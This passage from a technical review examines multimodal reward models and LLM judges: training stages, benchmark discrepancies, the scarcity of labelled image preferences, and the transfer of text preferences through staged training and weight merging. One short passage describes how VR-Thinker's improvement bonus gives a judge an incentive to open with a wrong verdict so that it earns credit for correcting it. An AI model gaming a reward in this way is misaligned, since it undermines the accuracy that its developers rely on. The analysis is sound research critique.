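The table below shows accuracy after each stage. The second column gives overall accuracy recalculated from the category scores, because the published overall figures again do not match them. The GenAI-Bench figures leave out ties.

| Stage | VL-RewardBench, published overall | Recalculated overall | Macro | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
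| Starting model | 67.5% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| After cold start | 66.9% | 61.7% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 78.9% |
| After GRPO | 73.8% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 82.3% |
| GRPO alone, no written reasoning | 69.0% | 63.5% | 67.4% | 71.3% | 78.4% |

The paper credits GRPO with the largest gains, but rejection sampling added more in every column of the results table. It added 5.2 points to published overall accuracy, compared with 1.7 for GRPO, and 3.4 points on GenAI-Bench images, compared with 0.5. The gap was much smaller on macro accuracy (3.3 points to 3.0) and video (3.6 to 3.4). However, part of the gain from rejection sampling only reversed losses from the cold start. On video generation, the cold start and rejection sampling together added 1.7 points over the starting model, and GRPO then added 3.4. It seems that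 the two methods contributed about equally on VL-RewardBench and that GRPO mattered more for video.

This result matters to anyone short of computing power. Rejection sampling is ordinary supervised training on a model's own successful outputs. The developers ran it on 8 processors, while GRPO used 64 of a different type.

In the last row of the table, GRPO without written reasoning raised published overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from modelling the reasoning process. But the version with reasoning was also trained on GPT-4o's rationales and with a round of rejection sampling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The fully trained judge also scored 73.1% when it gave its verdict without a rationale, against 73.8% with one, so writing rationales at test time contributed very little, although learning to write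 them may have improved the judge.

### Rewarding what the judge sees

Neither recipe checks whether the judge used the image correctly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows why that is a problem. The researchers took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning fluent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases. In just over half of those failures, it had answered correctly when asked about the image directly, so it could detect the relevant detail but did not use it when judging.

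Park and colleagues then trained judges to rank three versions of an answer: the correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. The GRPO reward is higher the closer the judge's ranking is to that order. Training reduced Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%, and the rate of errors it made despite seeing the image correctly from 14.1% to 7.6%. The test used the same kind of edit as the training, so the improvement would probably be smaller on naturally occurring mistakes.

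OmniVerifier-M1 rewards visual evidence directly, by checking the box that the judge draws around an error in an image. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of combining this reward with the accuracy reward. In joint training, the judge receives the box reward only if its verdict is also correct. In separate training, the images that contain errors appear a second time, in a task where the judge only has to locate the error. Separate training raised the benchmark scores of two models from 66.1% to 66.8% and from 67.1% to 68.0%.

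The paper calls this a substantial improvement, which is too strong for gains below one point. It argues on theoretical grounds that joint training almost eliminates the box reward early on, when verdicts are rarely correct. But a true-or-false judge gets about half its verdicts right by guessing, and these models started at around 65%, so most of the reward should have remained.

The benefit of boxes also depends on the task. With separate training, the model that started from an earlier OmniVerifier rose from 52.7% to 71.0% accuracy on counting but fell from 72.8% to 58.9% on a robotics category. Rewarding a model for locating errors seems to help when the error has a clear location and may hurt elsewhere.

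Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VR-Thinker* that one video frame takes up about 500 tokens, so most judges process only a small sample of frames. Their judge starts with eight and can retrieve more while it reasons. To save space, it drops older frames after a few rounds and keeps short written notes on them.

The reward has several parts besides format:

- **Accuracy.** Half depends on the overall verdict and half on separate verdicts for each quality dimension. With three dimensions and three options for each verdict, there are 81 possible combinations, so full marks by luck are rare. A guesser still averages a third of the reward, however, because each correct part earns credit.
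- **Improvement.** The judge earns a bonus when its provisional verdicts become more accurate as it looks at more frames.
- **Exploration.** Outputs that request frames earn extra when too few of the samples for that prompt do so. Without this, the judge tends to fall back on reasoning from text alone.

The improvement bonus has a flaw. It adds up the changes in accuracy from one step to the next, and the intermediate steps cancel out:

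bonus = k × (final accuracy − first accuracy)

With the bonus for corrections, a judge that starts with the wrong verdict and fixes it receives a higher reward than one that was right from the beginning. This gives the judge an incentive to start with a wrong verdict, but the bonus was useful overall, since removing it lowered accuracy in the developers' tests.

On video pairs without ties, Wang and colleagues report that VR-Thinker scores 82.3% on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, another test of generated video. They list the older UnifiedReward-Think at 80.4% and 79.1%, but the UnifiedReward-Think paper had reported 82.3% and 80.5%, the same as VR-Thinker's scores. VR-Thinker therefore leads on these two tests only if Wang and colleagues' figures for the older model are right.

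The results on long videos are more persuasive. On the longest 10% of GenAI-Bench videos, VR-Thinker scored 81.4%, only 0.9 points below its result on the full set, while UnifiedReward-Think dropped by 4.0 points to 76.4%. VR-Thinker was also less accurate when random frames replaced the ones it selected, which suggests that it selects useful frames.

### One judge for many tasks

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the simple format and accuracy rewards and varied the tasks instead. Their model, MT-RL-Judge, learned six yes-or-no tasks about single images, covering safety, visual quality and agreement with a text description. They compared its macro-F1 with that of supervised judges and of separate reinforcement learning judges for each task. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "yes" and "no" cases so that the more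 common answer does not dominate.

MT-RL-Judge came first on only two of the six tasks, although the paper says it consistently achieves the best overall performance. It averaged 79.7, while the supervised judge trained on all six tasks and the set of separate reinforcement learning judges both averaged 79.9. It fell behind the supervised judge because of the safety task, on which it scored 85.2 and the supervised judge scored 89.5.

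Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage on an unfamiliar format. Wu and colleagues gave the judges pairs of images and asked which was better, although they had been trained only on single images. On safety, the supervised judge scored 49.4, well below the untrained model's 73.1, while MT-RL-Judge reached 82.2. On agreement with a description, MT-RL-Judge scored 60.6, only slightly above the untrained model's 59.4.

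This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve flexibility that supervised training destroys, but it doesn't show which part of the method is responsible. The supervised judge had learned to reply with a single word, while MT-RL-Judge had learned to reason before answering. A supervised judge trained on rationales would have been a fairer comparison.

### Reasoning judges and scalar models on the same data

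The strongest claim for reinforcement learning in the *R1-Reward* paper is that it makes better use of data. A scalar model trained on the same 200,000 pairs reached a macro accuracy of only 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, against R1-Reward's 71.4%. But *BaseReward*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with the same pairs and base model and got 75.6% from a scalar model.

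A 22-point difference between two versions of the same baseline means that the first was badly trained. The design of the scoring layer explains some of the difference. In *BaseReward*, a single linear layer scored 70.3%, and two layers with a nonlinear function between them scored 75.6%. But the original baseline also had two layers, and even the single-layer version beat it easily, so other training settings, such as the learning rate, probably account for most of it. The original result is therefore not good evidence that scalar models need more data.

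Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning judge's score by 9.7 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 7.3 on VL-RewardBench. A third of the improvement on Multimodal RewardBench came from code, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 79.6%. Safety improved by only 3.9 points because the cold start had already brought it to 95.7%. *BaseReward* reports an overall score, the mean of the two benchmarks, of 76.8% for the trained reasoning judge and 70.0% for the scalar model.

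On VL-RewardBench alone, whether the scalar model or the reasoning judge scores higher depends on how the results are averaged. The scalar model was 16 points better on general prompts and 4 points better on reasoning, but 7 points worse on hallucination. It leads on macro accuracy, by 75.6% to 71.4%, but the reasoning judge leads by 77.2% to 76.1% when categories are weighted by their number of pairs. Oddly, the judge that writes out its reasoning does worse on the reasoning category. The results suggest that its rationales help most with checking claims against the image.

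The comparison has two other weaknesses. The reasoning judge's scores match those in the R1-Reward paper, except that the general and reasoning columns are swapped, so the researchers probably copied them instead of retraining the judge. They also did not apply reinforcement learning to a generative judge that gives only a verdict, which would have been the natural way to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of writing rationales.

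Zhang and colleagues also trained a small vision-language model with each of two judges, R1-Reward and their final scalar model. The scalar model gave better results on seven of nine measures, mostly by about a point or less, although the paper says it was better on every benchmark. It had also learned from 2.8 million pairs, 14 times as many as R1-Reward. R1-Reward clearly needed more computation, because for each question it compared 56 ordered pairs of answers and wrote a rationale for each pair, while the scalar model scored eight answers. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, a simple rule that checked the final answer gave 63.1%, against 61.2% for R1-Reward and 60.9% for the scalar model. Using the rule first and the scalar model's score for answers that failed it gave the best result, 64.3%.

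## Why labelled preferences about images are scarce

Every judge described so far learned from stored labels. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues call the lack of labelled preferences about images "a fundamental barrier" to scaling this kind of training, and describe annotating large new datasets as "prohibitively expensive". The shortage is specifically of pairs of answers about the same image or video that people have compared carefully and that anyone can download. Other kinds of image preferences are more plentiful. One public collection has about two million pairs, and people have made millions of choices between generated images.

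### Counting the labels

The table below lists the main public collections. The sizes of the first five come from *R1-Reward* by Zhang and colleagues, and those of MMPR and the OLMo 2 mix come from *BaseReward*. For generated images, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) compares its own collection, HPD v2, with two older ones, and *HPSv3* (2025) describes a larger successor. The text collections include about a million pairs from six open sources, which Wang, Mu and colleagues merged in *GRAM-R²* (2025).

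| Collection | What the labels compare | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | Answers about images and video | 105,740 pairs as used by R1-Reward; 120,000 in full | People |
| VLFeedback | Answers about images | 80,258 | AI model |
| RLAIF-V | Answers about images | 74,802 | AI models |
| POVID | Answers about images | 17,184 | Deliberately corrupted answers serve as the losers |
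| WildVision-Battle | Answers about images | 10,383 | People |
| MMPR | Answers about images | About 2 million | Automated |
| ImageReward | Generated images | 137,000 | People |
| Pick-a-Pic | Generated images | 584,000 | Users of a web application |
| HPD v2 | Generated images | 798,000 | People |
| HPSv3 | Generated images | 1.17 million | People, including Midjourney users |
| HelpSteer3 | Text | 40,500 | People |
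| UltraFeedback | Text | About 300,000 pairs | GPT-4 |
| OLMo 2 preference mix | Text | 378,000 | Mostly AI models |
| GRAM-R² | Text | About 1 million | People and AI models |

Among the six collections of answers about images, only MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle record human choices. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists three older human-labelled sets: M-HalDetect with 16,000 examples, LLaVA-RLHF with 10,000 and RLHF-V with 1,400. The five sets together have about 158,000 examples, three quarters of them in MM-RLHF. The examples differ in how much information they contain. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that crowdworkers for LLaVA-RLHF chose between two responses, while RLHF-V's annotators corrected individual mistakes in a response.

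Companies hold more preference data than is public. Meta, for example, used seven-point human ratings and optional corrections for Llama 3.1, but did not release them. Published complaints about scarcity are therefore about open data, and are little evidence of how much the largest developers have.

Pair counts also exaggerate how many judgements people made. MM-RLHF's 120,000 pairs come from rankings of the answers to 29,997 questions. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, but if an annotator puts A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C already follows. The 645,090 comparisons in HPD v2's training set come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by one person.

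The extra pairs may not help much in training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page describes GPT-4 ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts. Developers can extract several pairs from each prompt. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained one scalar model on 300,000 of these pairs and another on only the 63,000 with the largest score gaps. The model trained on the smaller set averaged 76.9% on two text-only test sets, compared with 75.3% for the other model.

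### How abundant text labels really are

*MSRL* treats text preferences as plentiful and relies on the million labelled pairs from GRAM-R². The GRAM-R² paper names the six sources of those pairs but doesn't give their shares, so readers can't tell how many of the labels are human. Among the sources, PKU-SafeRLHF contains human preferences, CodeUltraFeedback uses a language model as the judge, and MultiPref has both kinds. Unified-Feedback merges older human and AI collections. Language models probably produced a large part of the million labels.

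*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the text collection in the table with only human labels, has about a third as many examples as MM-RLHF has pairs. Larger collections of human text preferences exist, but size alone does not make them useful. For instance, SHP has 348,000 pairs based on Reddit votes, but a scalar model trained on it averaged 61.8% on the same two text test sets, 15 points below the model trained on 63,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

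Several researchers worked on both MSRL and the earlier GRAM-R², which describes text labels very differently. In GRAM-R², Wang and colleagues wrote that "the scarcity of the initial labeled preference data" limited their method, and they had their model label another 1.5 million pairs. Text labels look abundant next to image labels only if labels made by models count. If they do, MMPR's two million pairs count too, and the comparison depends on how well models can label each kind of data.

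In early 2025, researchers had good reason to distrust models' preference labels for images. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on only 58.2% of pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, reached 82.4%, and newer models have since scored above 90% on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench. Human labels are therefore less necessary than when researchers built MM-RLHF, although a judge trained on a model's labels can still learn that model's mistakes.

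### What it takes to compare two answers

An annotator only has to read one sign to label the traffic-light pair. A long description of the same photograph might mention the lanes, the vehicles, the colours of the signals and the wording of other signs. The annotator then has to check every statement in each competing answer against the image.

MM-RLHF provides the best public record of the effort that labelling takes. Its annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and then ranked the answers. The work took more than 50 annotators and eight supervising experts two months. Zhang and colleagues report an average of more than eight minutes per question with long answers, although their appendix gives six.

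The 9,575 such questions about images took almost 1,300 hours at eight minutes each. They produced 41,163 pairs, so each pair took just under two minutes. If all 29,997 questions had taken eight minutes each, the total would be 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is probably too high for the first round of annotation, because short answers take less time, but it leaves out expert review and the relabelling of poor examples.

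At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, 4,000 hours would cost $100,000. At the $250 an hour that specialists received for Multimodal RewardBench, they would cost $1 million. A dataset of a million pairs made the same way would take about 33,000 hours and cost between $0.8 million and $8 million. Few university groups could afford that, but "prohibitively expensive" is too strong for a company that trains large models.

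Annotators also need enough expertise to notice when a question is faulty. In one example from MM-RLHF, a geometry problem did not give enough information to calculate the side length it required. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, acting as annotator, ranked one of the wrong answers first. The human annotator recognised that the problem could not be solved. In another example, the question was about a detail that did not appear in the image.

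Ties create more work for annotators. When all the answers were poor, MM-RLHF's annotators wrote a correct one, and when several were equally good, they added errors to create a worse answer. This keeps the question usable, but some pairs then contain text that a person wrote or altered, and a judge could learn to recognise the editing instead of checking the image.

Raw questions, by contrast, are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues started with more than 10 million examples and selected about 0.3% of them for annotation. They kept questions with near-identical wording because the right answer depends on the image. A label for one photograph of a junction therefore doesn't show the right answer for another junction, even if the question is the same.

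### Video and disagreement

Labelling video takes even longer. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set whose question-answering videos average 207 seconds. Three annotators together spend more than ten minutes watching one such video before they compare any answers.

The *Omni-Reward* test set also shows how much labelling can be discarded. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for judging the responses and then labelled each pair independently. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the preferences conflicted. If the 15% is a share of the examples left after the first cut, about 65% were kept, and the final 3,725 pairs required about 5,700 examples. Ordinary comparisons might lose fewer examples, since many of these losses came from the criteria.

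Agreement rates from other projects are hard to compare with this one. The annotators of VL-RewardBench reached a kappa of 0.70 on answers about images, and *HPSv3* reports 80% "convergence" among 20 professional artists on generated pictures. Kappa, unlike a raw percentage, corrects for chance agreement, so these figures don't show which task causes more disagreement.

The existing labels are unevenly spread. Most examples in UnifiedReward's training set are scores for single outputs. By Wang and colleagues' counts, only 88,000 are pairs: 36,000 of generated images, 25,000 of answers about images, 17,000 of answers about video, and 10,000 of generated video.

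*Omni-Reward*'s training data has a similar imbalance. Of its 248,000 general preference pairs, 133,000 compare answers about images, 50,000 compare text and at least 50,000 compare generated images. That leaves at most 15,000 for generated video. Jin and colleagues found that existing judges did particularly poorly on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images, for which preference data is even rarer.

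### Why reinforcement learning feels the shortage more

The accuracy reward needs a preference label for every pair, but a vision-language model can learn a lot from images and captions without such labels.

RLVR at least doesn't need written reasons, which are hard to use even when annotators supply them. MM-RLHF's annotators explained their scores, but their comments were so brief that training on them directly didn't significantly improve results. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand the comments before training on them.

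The supply of useful labels also shrinks as the judge improves, because unanimous verdicts on a pair provide no training signal. If a judge is right 95% of the time and gives eight independent verdicts on each pair, it would learn from only about 34,000 of 100,000 labelled pairs in one pass. The real number is probably lower, because a judge's verdicts on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together.

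The most useful pairs are clear to a careful person but difficult for the judge. Hurried annotators are also most likely to mislabel these pairs. Keeping only pairs with near-unanimous votes makes the labels more reliable, but can remove the subtle differences the judge still needs to learn.

A small set of labelled preferences is enough to start training a reward model with RLVR. Jin and colleagues trained a reasoning judge on 3% of *Omni-Reward*'s 317,000 training pairs, or roughly 9,500. Developers can also reuse labels, as R1-Reward did by going through its hard pairs five times. The shortage matters more for developers who want to continue this training at the scale of text-only models.

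### Millions of votes on generated images

The strongest evidence against a general shortage comes from image generation, where the four collections in the table contain about 2.7 million comparisons, though some may overlap. A person can often choose between two pictures in seconds, without reading a long answer or checking a list of facts. Some of the labels also come from people's ordinary use of a service. Pick-a-Pic gathered choices from users of a web application, and *HPSv3* took its Midjourney preferences from the chat platform Discord.

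Such labels can also be collected carefully. For the rest of its data, *HPSv3* required annotators to match the reference label on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, which random guessing would achieve about 0.6% of the time. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and training used only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%.

These votes are less useful for judging answers about images. They record which picture people liked, and a voter may prefer the more attractive picture of a junction even if its sign has the wrong number of arrows. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested whether reward models trained on such votes could still interpret an image. They gave each model an image with a correct and an incorrect description and checked which description scored higher.

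The HPSv3 reward model averaged 76.5% on these tests, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model it started from. On Winoground, where the two descriptions mention the same things in different arrangements, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9%. But preference training improved its accuracy in predicting human votes on the ImageReward test set from 56.6% to 66.8%. The older ImageReward model had already reached 65.1% on that set with about an eighth as many training comparisons, though it had the advantage of being tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

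The drop in visual understanding may be smaller than it looks. HPSv3 was trained to compare two images for one description, whereas the test compares two descriptions for one image. Adding the same number to every score for a particular description would leave the training loss unchanged but could reverse the test result. Some of the errors could therefore come from scores that are not comparable across descriptions.

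Su and colleagues also have evidence from image selection, which avoids this problem because all the candidates share one prompt. They trained a reward model on ordinary preference data plus pairs made from existing visual question datasets without new human annotation. On prompts that specify objects, positions and quantities, it selected better images than HPSv3, which was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

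### Whether more pairs make a better judge

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained two scalar models on preferences between answers about images. One used MMPR, an automated collection of two million pairs, and the other used R1-Reward's 200,000 pairs, about half of which have human labels. The model trained on the smaller set has the higher published average across the multimodal test sets, 74.0% against 64.0%, which seems to show that quality matters more than quantity.

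The separate results are less clear:

| Test set | MMPR, 2 million pairs | R1-Reward data, 200,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 78.7% | 75.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 69.8% | 61.7% to 67.9%, depending on the table |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, ordinary accuracy | 64.1% | 89.4% |

Training on MMPR gave better results on two of the three test sets. The smaller R1-Reward collection gave a higher average because of MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has only 170 pairs and draws on the same annotation project as half of the R1-Reward training data. MMPR may also have an advantage on VL-RewardBench, whose hallucination pairs come from existing preference datasets. The model trained on MMPR scored 95.5% on hallucination, against 78.4% for the model trained on the R1-Reward data, but only 60.7% on reasoning, against 68.6%.

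## What text-only preference data teaches about image tasks

A judge that could learn most of its task from text would need fewer image labels. Since 2024, some developers have tried training a vision-language model on text preference pairs alone, while others have combined text pairs with image pairs. One group merged the weights of two existing models without further training.

### Why text might be enough

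A vision-language model has three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small projector converts those numbers into a form that the language model can take in alongside words. The language layers then process the image and the text together. The same layers therefore handle two answers about a poem and two answers about a photograph, and the case for transfer rests on three premises:

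1. Much of what makes one answer better than another lies in its text.
2. Language layers that learn these standards from text still apply them when an image is present.
3. The visual ability that the model acquired before preference training supplies the facts.

Suppose a photograph shows a café board that lists coffee at $4, and someone asks what three coffees would cost. A judge can tell from the text alone that an answer mocking the person for not reading the board is worse than a polite one, and that an answer saying 3 × 4 = 14 is wrong. But if the answer says 3 × 5 = 15, the arithmetic is right, and the judge has to read the board to find the mistake.

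Suppose an otherwise correct answer mentions a blue car by the door, but the car in the photograph is another colour. The statement is fluent and plausible, and only the photograph shows that it is wrong. A judge trained on text can catch the error only if it has learned that false statements make an answer worse, applies that standard to pictures, and identifies the colour correctly.

### One reward model per dataset

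*BaseReward* provides the most direct test. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained a separate scalar model on each of 11 preference datasets, five with images and six with text only. The paper gives detailed results for seven of the datasets, leaving out three that helped little and one that largely duplicated another.

The first four columns of results below come from Multimodal RewardBench and the last two from VL-RewardBench. All figures are percentages.

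| Training data | Pairs | Visual question answering | Knowledge | Mathematics | Safety and bias | Hallucination | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 79.5 | 61.6 | Not given | 81.7 | 92.4 | 71.7 |
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 84.0 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 97.7 | 95.5 | 80.0 |
| R1-Reward data (images) | 200,000 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 79.0 | 38.2 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| WildChat and other sources (text) | 63,000 | 83.8 | 67.8 | 73.2 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 75.5 |
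| Tulu 3 (text) | 65,000 | 83.0 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 (text) | 378,000 | 85.6 | 65.4 | 73.9 | 85.4 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| UltraFeedback, largest score gaps (text) | 63,000 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 56.9 |

On visual question answering, the models trained on text scored 83.0% to 85.8%, and those trained on images scored 79.5% to 84.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the text-trained models did at least as well but were not clearly better. Some of the labels may also be predictable from the wording of the answers.

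On hallucination, the text models scored 57.6% to 62.6%, against 78.4% to 95.5% for the image models. Part of this gap may arise because the test's hallucination pairs resemble the image training data. But even the weakest image model scored almost 16 points above the best text model, far more than chance would explain.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for verdicts without training it on text preferences, it scored 77.7% on visual question answering, 65.9% on mathematics, 44.2% on general prompts and 58.3% on hallucination. The text-trained models did clearly better on the first three but about the same on hallucination. Small differences mean little here, because the untrained model wrote its verdicts while the text-trained models gave scalar scores. Still, the results suggest that text preferences taught the models almost nothing about spotting false claims about an image.

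More text did not help with hallucination either. The OLMo 2 set is about six times the size of the other text sets, but the model trained on it scored lowest on hallucination.

The paper credits text data with large improvements in safety and mathematics. The mathematics results don't support this, since the models trained on text scored 72.8% to 76.7% and the two models trained on images with published scores got 75.1% and 79.0%. On safety, the best result came from the image dataset MMPR. The text sets have a higher average mainly because the model trained on the R1-Reward data scored 38.2%. Safety scores among the text sets ranged from 60.2% to 94.7%, so the content of a text set matters a great deal.

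The table above omits VL-RewardBench's reasoning category because the published figures for the text models appear to be wrong. Each of the four models has a reasoning score equal to both its average and the mean of its other two category scores. Another table in the paper gives lower overall scores for the same models. If those are plain averages of the three categories, as they are for the image models, the text models' real reasoning scores are between about 41% and 60%, compared with 55.4% to 68.6% for the image models.

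Text datasets generally did better than image datasets on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Five of the six text datasets produced models with ordinary accuracy between 78.8% and 84.7%, while four of the five image datasets gave 61.8% to 72.4%. The fifth image dataset, R1-Reward, gave 89.4%, but it partly shares its source with the test. The test is too small to rank the text datasets reliably, but the results suggest that a good text collection can be more useful than a poorly matched image collection.

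Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on image preferences helps a model judge text. They trained one vision-language model on the seven datasets in the table and another on only the four text sets. The extra 2.3 million image pairs did not improve results on two text benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Two language models without vision, trained on the same text, did better than both. The researchers therefore recommend a separate text-only reward model for judging text.

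The paper overstates its findings when it says that training on virtually any text set beats training on images alone for judging text. The model trained on the R1-Reward data averaged 71.2% on the two text benchmarks, the same as Tulu 3 and higher than two other text sets, at 61.8% and 65.1%.

### Text first, then images

A reward model can also train on text preferences before it trains on images. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a scalar reward model in three phases, starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open vision-language model. The model learned first from text pairs in UltraFeedback, then from image preferences with a caption in place of each image, and finally from the images themselves. The image preferences came from RLAIF-V, whose labels are AI-generated.

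The researchers did not use all the text, because some text preferences conflict with what matters for images. To choose the pairs, they calculated each pair's gradient, which is the direction in which training on that pair would push the model's weights. They compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and gave every pair a distance score:

cᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ OT(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the pair being scored, and the gⱼ are the gradients of n = 5,000 pairs from the next phase. OT is the optimal transport distance, the smallest total movement needed to rearrange one set of values into another. A low score means that the pair would teach the model something similar to what the next phase teaches. Selection runs backwards, so the image pairs determine which caption pairs to keep, and the kept caption pairs determine which text pairs to keep. The final recipe used 10,000 caption pairs and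 20,000 of the 340,000 text pairs.

The table below shows the results when different versions of the reward model picked the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER measures how often responses contain a hallucination, so lower is better. GPT-4 scores the responses on LLaVA-Bench, where higher is better.

| Reward model's training | AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
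| No reward model | 37.1% | 66.7 |
| Images only | 29.0% | 73.6 |
| Three phases, randomly chosen text and captions | 26.9% | 77.2 |
| Three phases, selected text and captions | 23.9% | 82.0 |
| Captions, then images | 26.7% | 71.3 |
| Text, then images | 24.9% | 78.0 |
| All three kinds mixed together | 31.1% | 74.1 |

A reward model trained only on images reduced hallucination by 8.1 points. Adding text, captions and the selection method increased the reduction to 13.2 points. The paper highlights the full reduction and attributes it to the extensive use of text preferences, but the three additions together account for only 5.1 points. That is still a useful improvement, and most of it remained without the caption phase.

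The order of training also mattered. Mixing all three kinds of data produced more hallucinations than training on images alone. Reinforcement learning with the mixed-data reward model gave a hallucination rate of 38.5%, slightly higher than with no preference training.

The most important result for the labelling shortage is that, after the text phase, 5,000 image pairs gave roughly the same performance as 83,000 without that phase, about 94% fewer. With no image pairs, results were worse, especially in reinforcement learning, so text replaced most of the image labels in this experiment but not all of them.

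Wang and colleagues report that every text collection they tried made the reward model more robust, but one collection led to worse results in reinforcement learning. With this set of 44,000 human preferences about helpfulness, the hallucination rate was 32.7%, compared with 29.1% for the reward model trained only on images. The win rate on MM-Instruct, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.1% to 47.0%. Human preferences for fuller, more accommodating answers may have trained the reward model to score detail above accuracy.

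### Merging a text judge into a vision-language model

Training on text could weaken a model's visual skills, and weight merging is meant to avoid this by skipping the training. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a vision-language model, with a scalar reward model trained on text. Both descend from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, so the weights in their language layers correspond. The merged reward model keeps the vision encoder from the vision-language model and the scoring layer from the text reward model.

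In one version, called task arithmetic, each weight in the shared layers becomes

merged = base + λ(vision-language model − base) + λ(reward model − base)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the vision-language model and 0.47 in the reward model. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. The paper's formula omits the first term, which must be a misprint, because without it the merged model would lose everything the base model had learned. A variant called DARE randomly drops some of the changes and scales up the rest. Another, TIES, keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts where the two models' changes to a weight have opposite signs.

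The method still used 400 labelled image pairs from RLAIF-V to choose settings such as λ. The labels probably made little difference, because accuracy on these pairs stayed between about 47% and 58% for all settings, with a five-point margin of error.

Li and colleagues tested two text reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM. They also ran the merged judges without the image, which shows directly whether a judge uses it. For each reward model, the table gives the accuracy of the merging method that scored highest on hallucination, on two categories of VL-RewardBench.

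| Judge | Hallucination, with image | Hallucination, without image | Reasoning, with image | Reasoning, without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model alone | 38.4% | – | 56.6% | – |
| Tulu-2.5-RM alone | – | 31.4% | – | 54.1% |
| Tulu-3-RM alone | – | 36.6% | – | 56.6% |
| Merged with Tulu-2.5-RM | 61.7% | 38.3% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Merged with Tulu-3-RM | 74.1% | 40.6% | 50.9% | 54.1% |

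Both text reward models did much worse than random guessing on hallucination tests, because an invented detail often makes an answer look more complete. In one example, the question is what is left on a tray. The right answer is two portions of fries, and the wrong one is two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM scored the right answer 0.57 and the wrong one 1.21. After merging, the right answer scored higher, 2.59 to 0.63.

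The merged judges clearly used the image to detect hallucinations, since their scores fell by 23 and 34 points without it. Their accuracy on reasoning changed by only about three points, down for one judge and up for the other, so those verdicts depended mainly on the text. This fits the premise that text contains much of what makes an answer better, although the judges scored between 51% and 61% on reasoning and so missed many mistakes.

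The 74.1% result is higher than any hallucination score from the text-trained models in *BaseReward*, so those scores are not a firm ceiling for text training. But it is the best result among ten merged models, and the same judge did worse than chance when choosing among eight answers to questions about text in photographs. It was right 28.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice. Tulu-3-RM alone scored 27.4%, so the merge seems to have carried over a bad preference along with the useful ones. The questions asked for a single word or phrase, and a judge that scores fuller answers higher would often pick the wrong one.

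The researchers also tried giving the text reward models a description of the image, which the vision-language model wrote with the question in view. On hallucination, this raised Tulu-2.5-RM from 31.4% to 37.8% and Tulu-3-RM from 36.6% to 40.5%, still well below chance. The descriptions may have left out the disputed details, or the reward models may never have learned to check an answer against a description.

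### A thousand written examples

In *Flex-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) used very little text but included the reasoning behind each verdict. They took rationales from JudgeLRM-7B, a text-only judge, and kept those whose ratings agreed with GPT-4o's. They then chose 1,000 examples with long rationales from the roughly 20,000 that remained, on the theory that longer reasoning indicates a harder case. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples took about an hour and a half on two GPUs.

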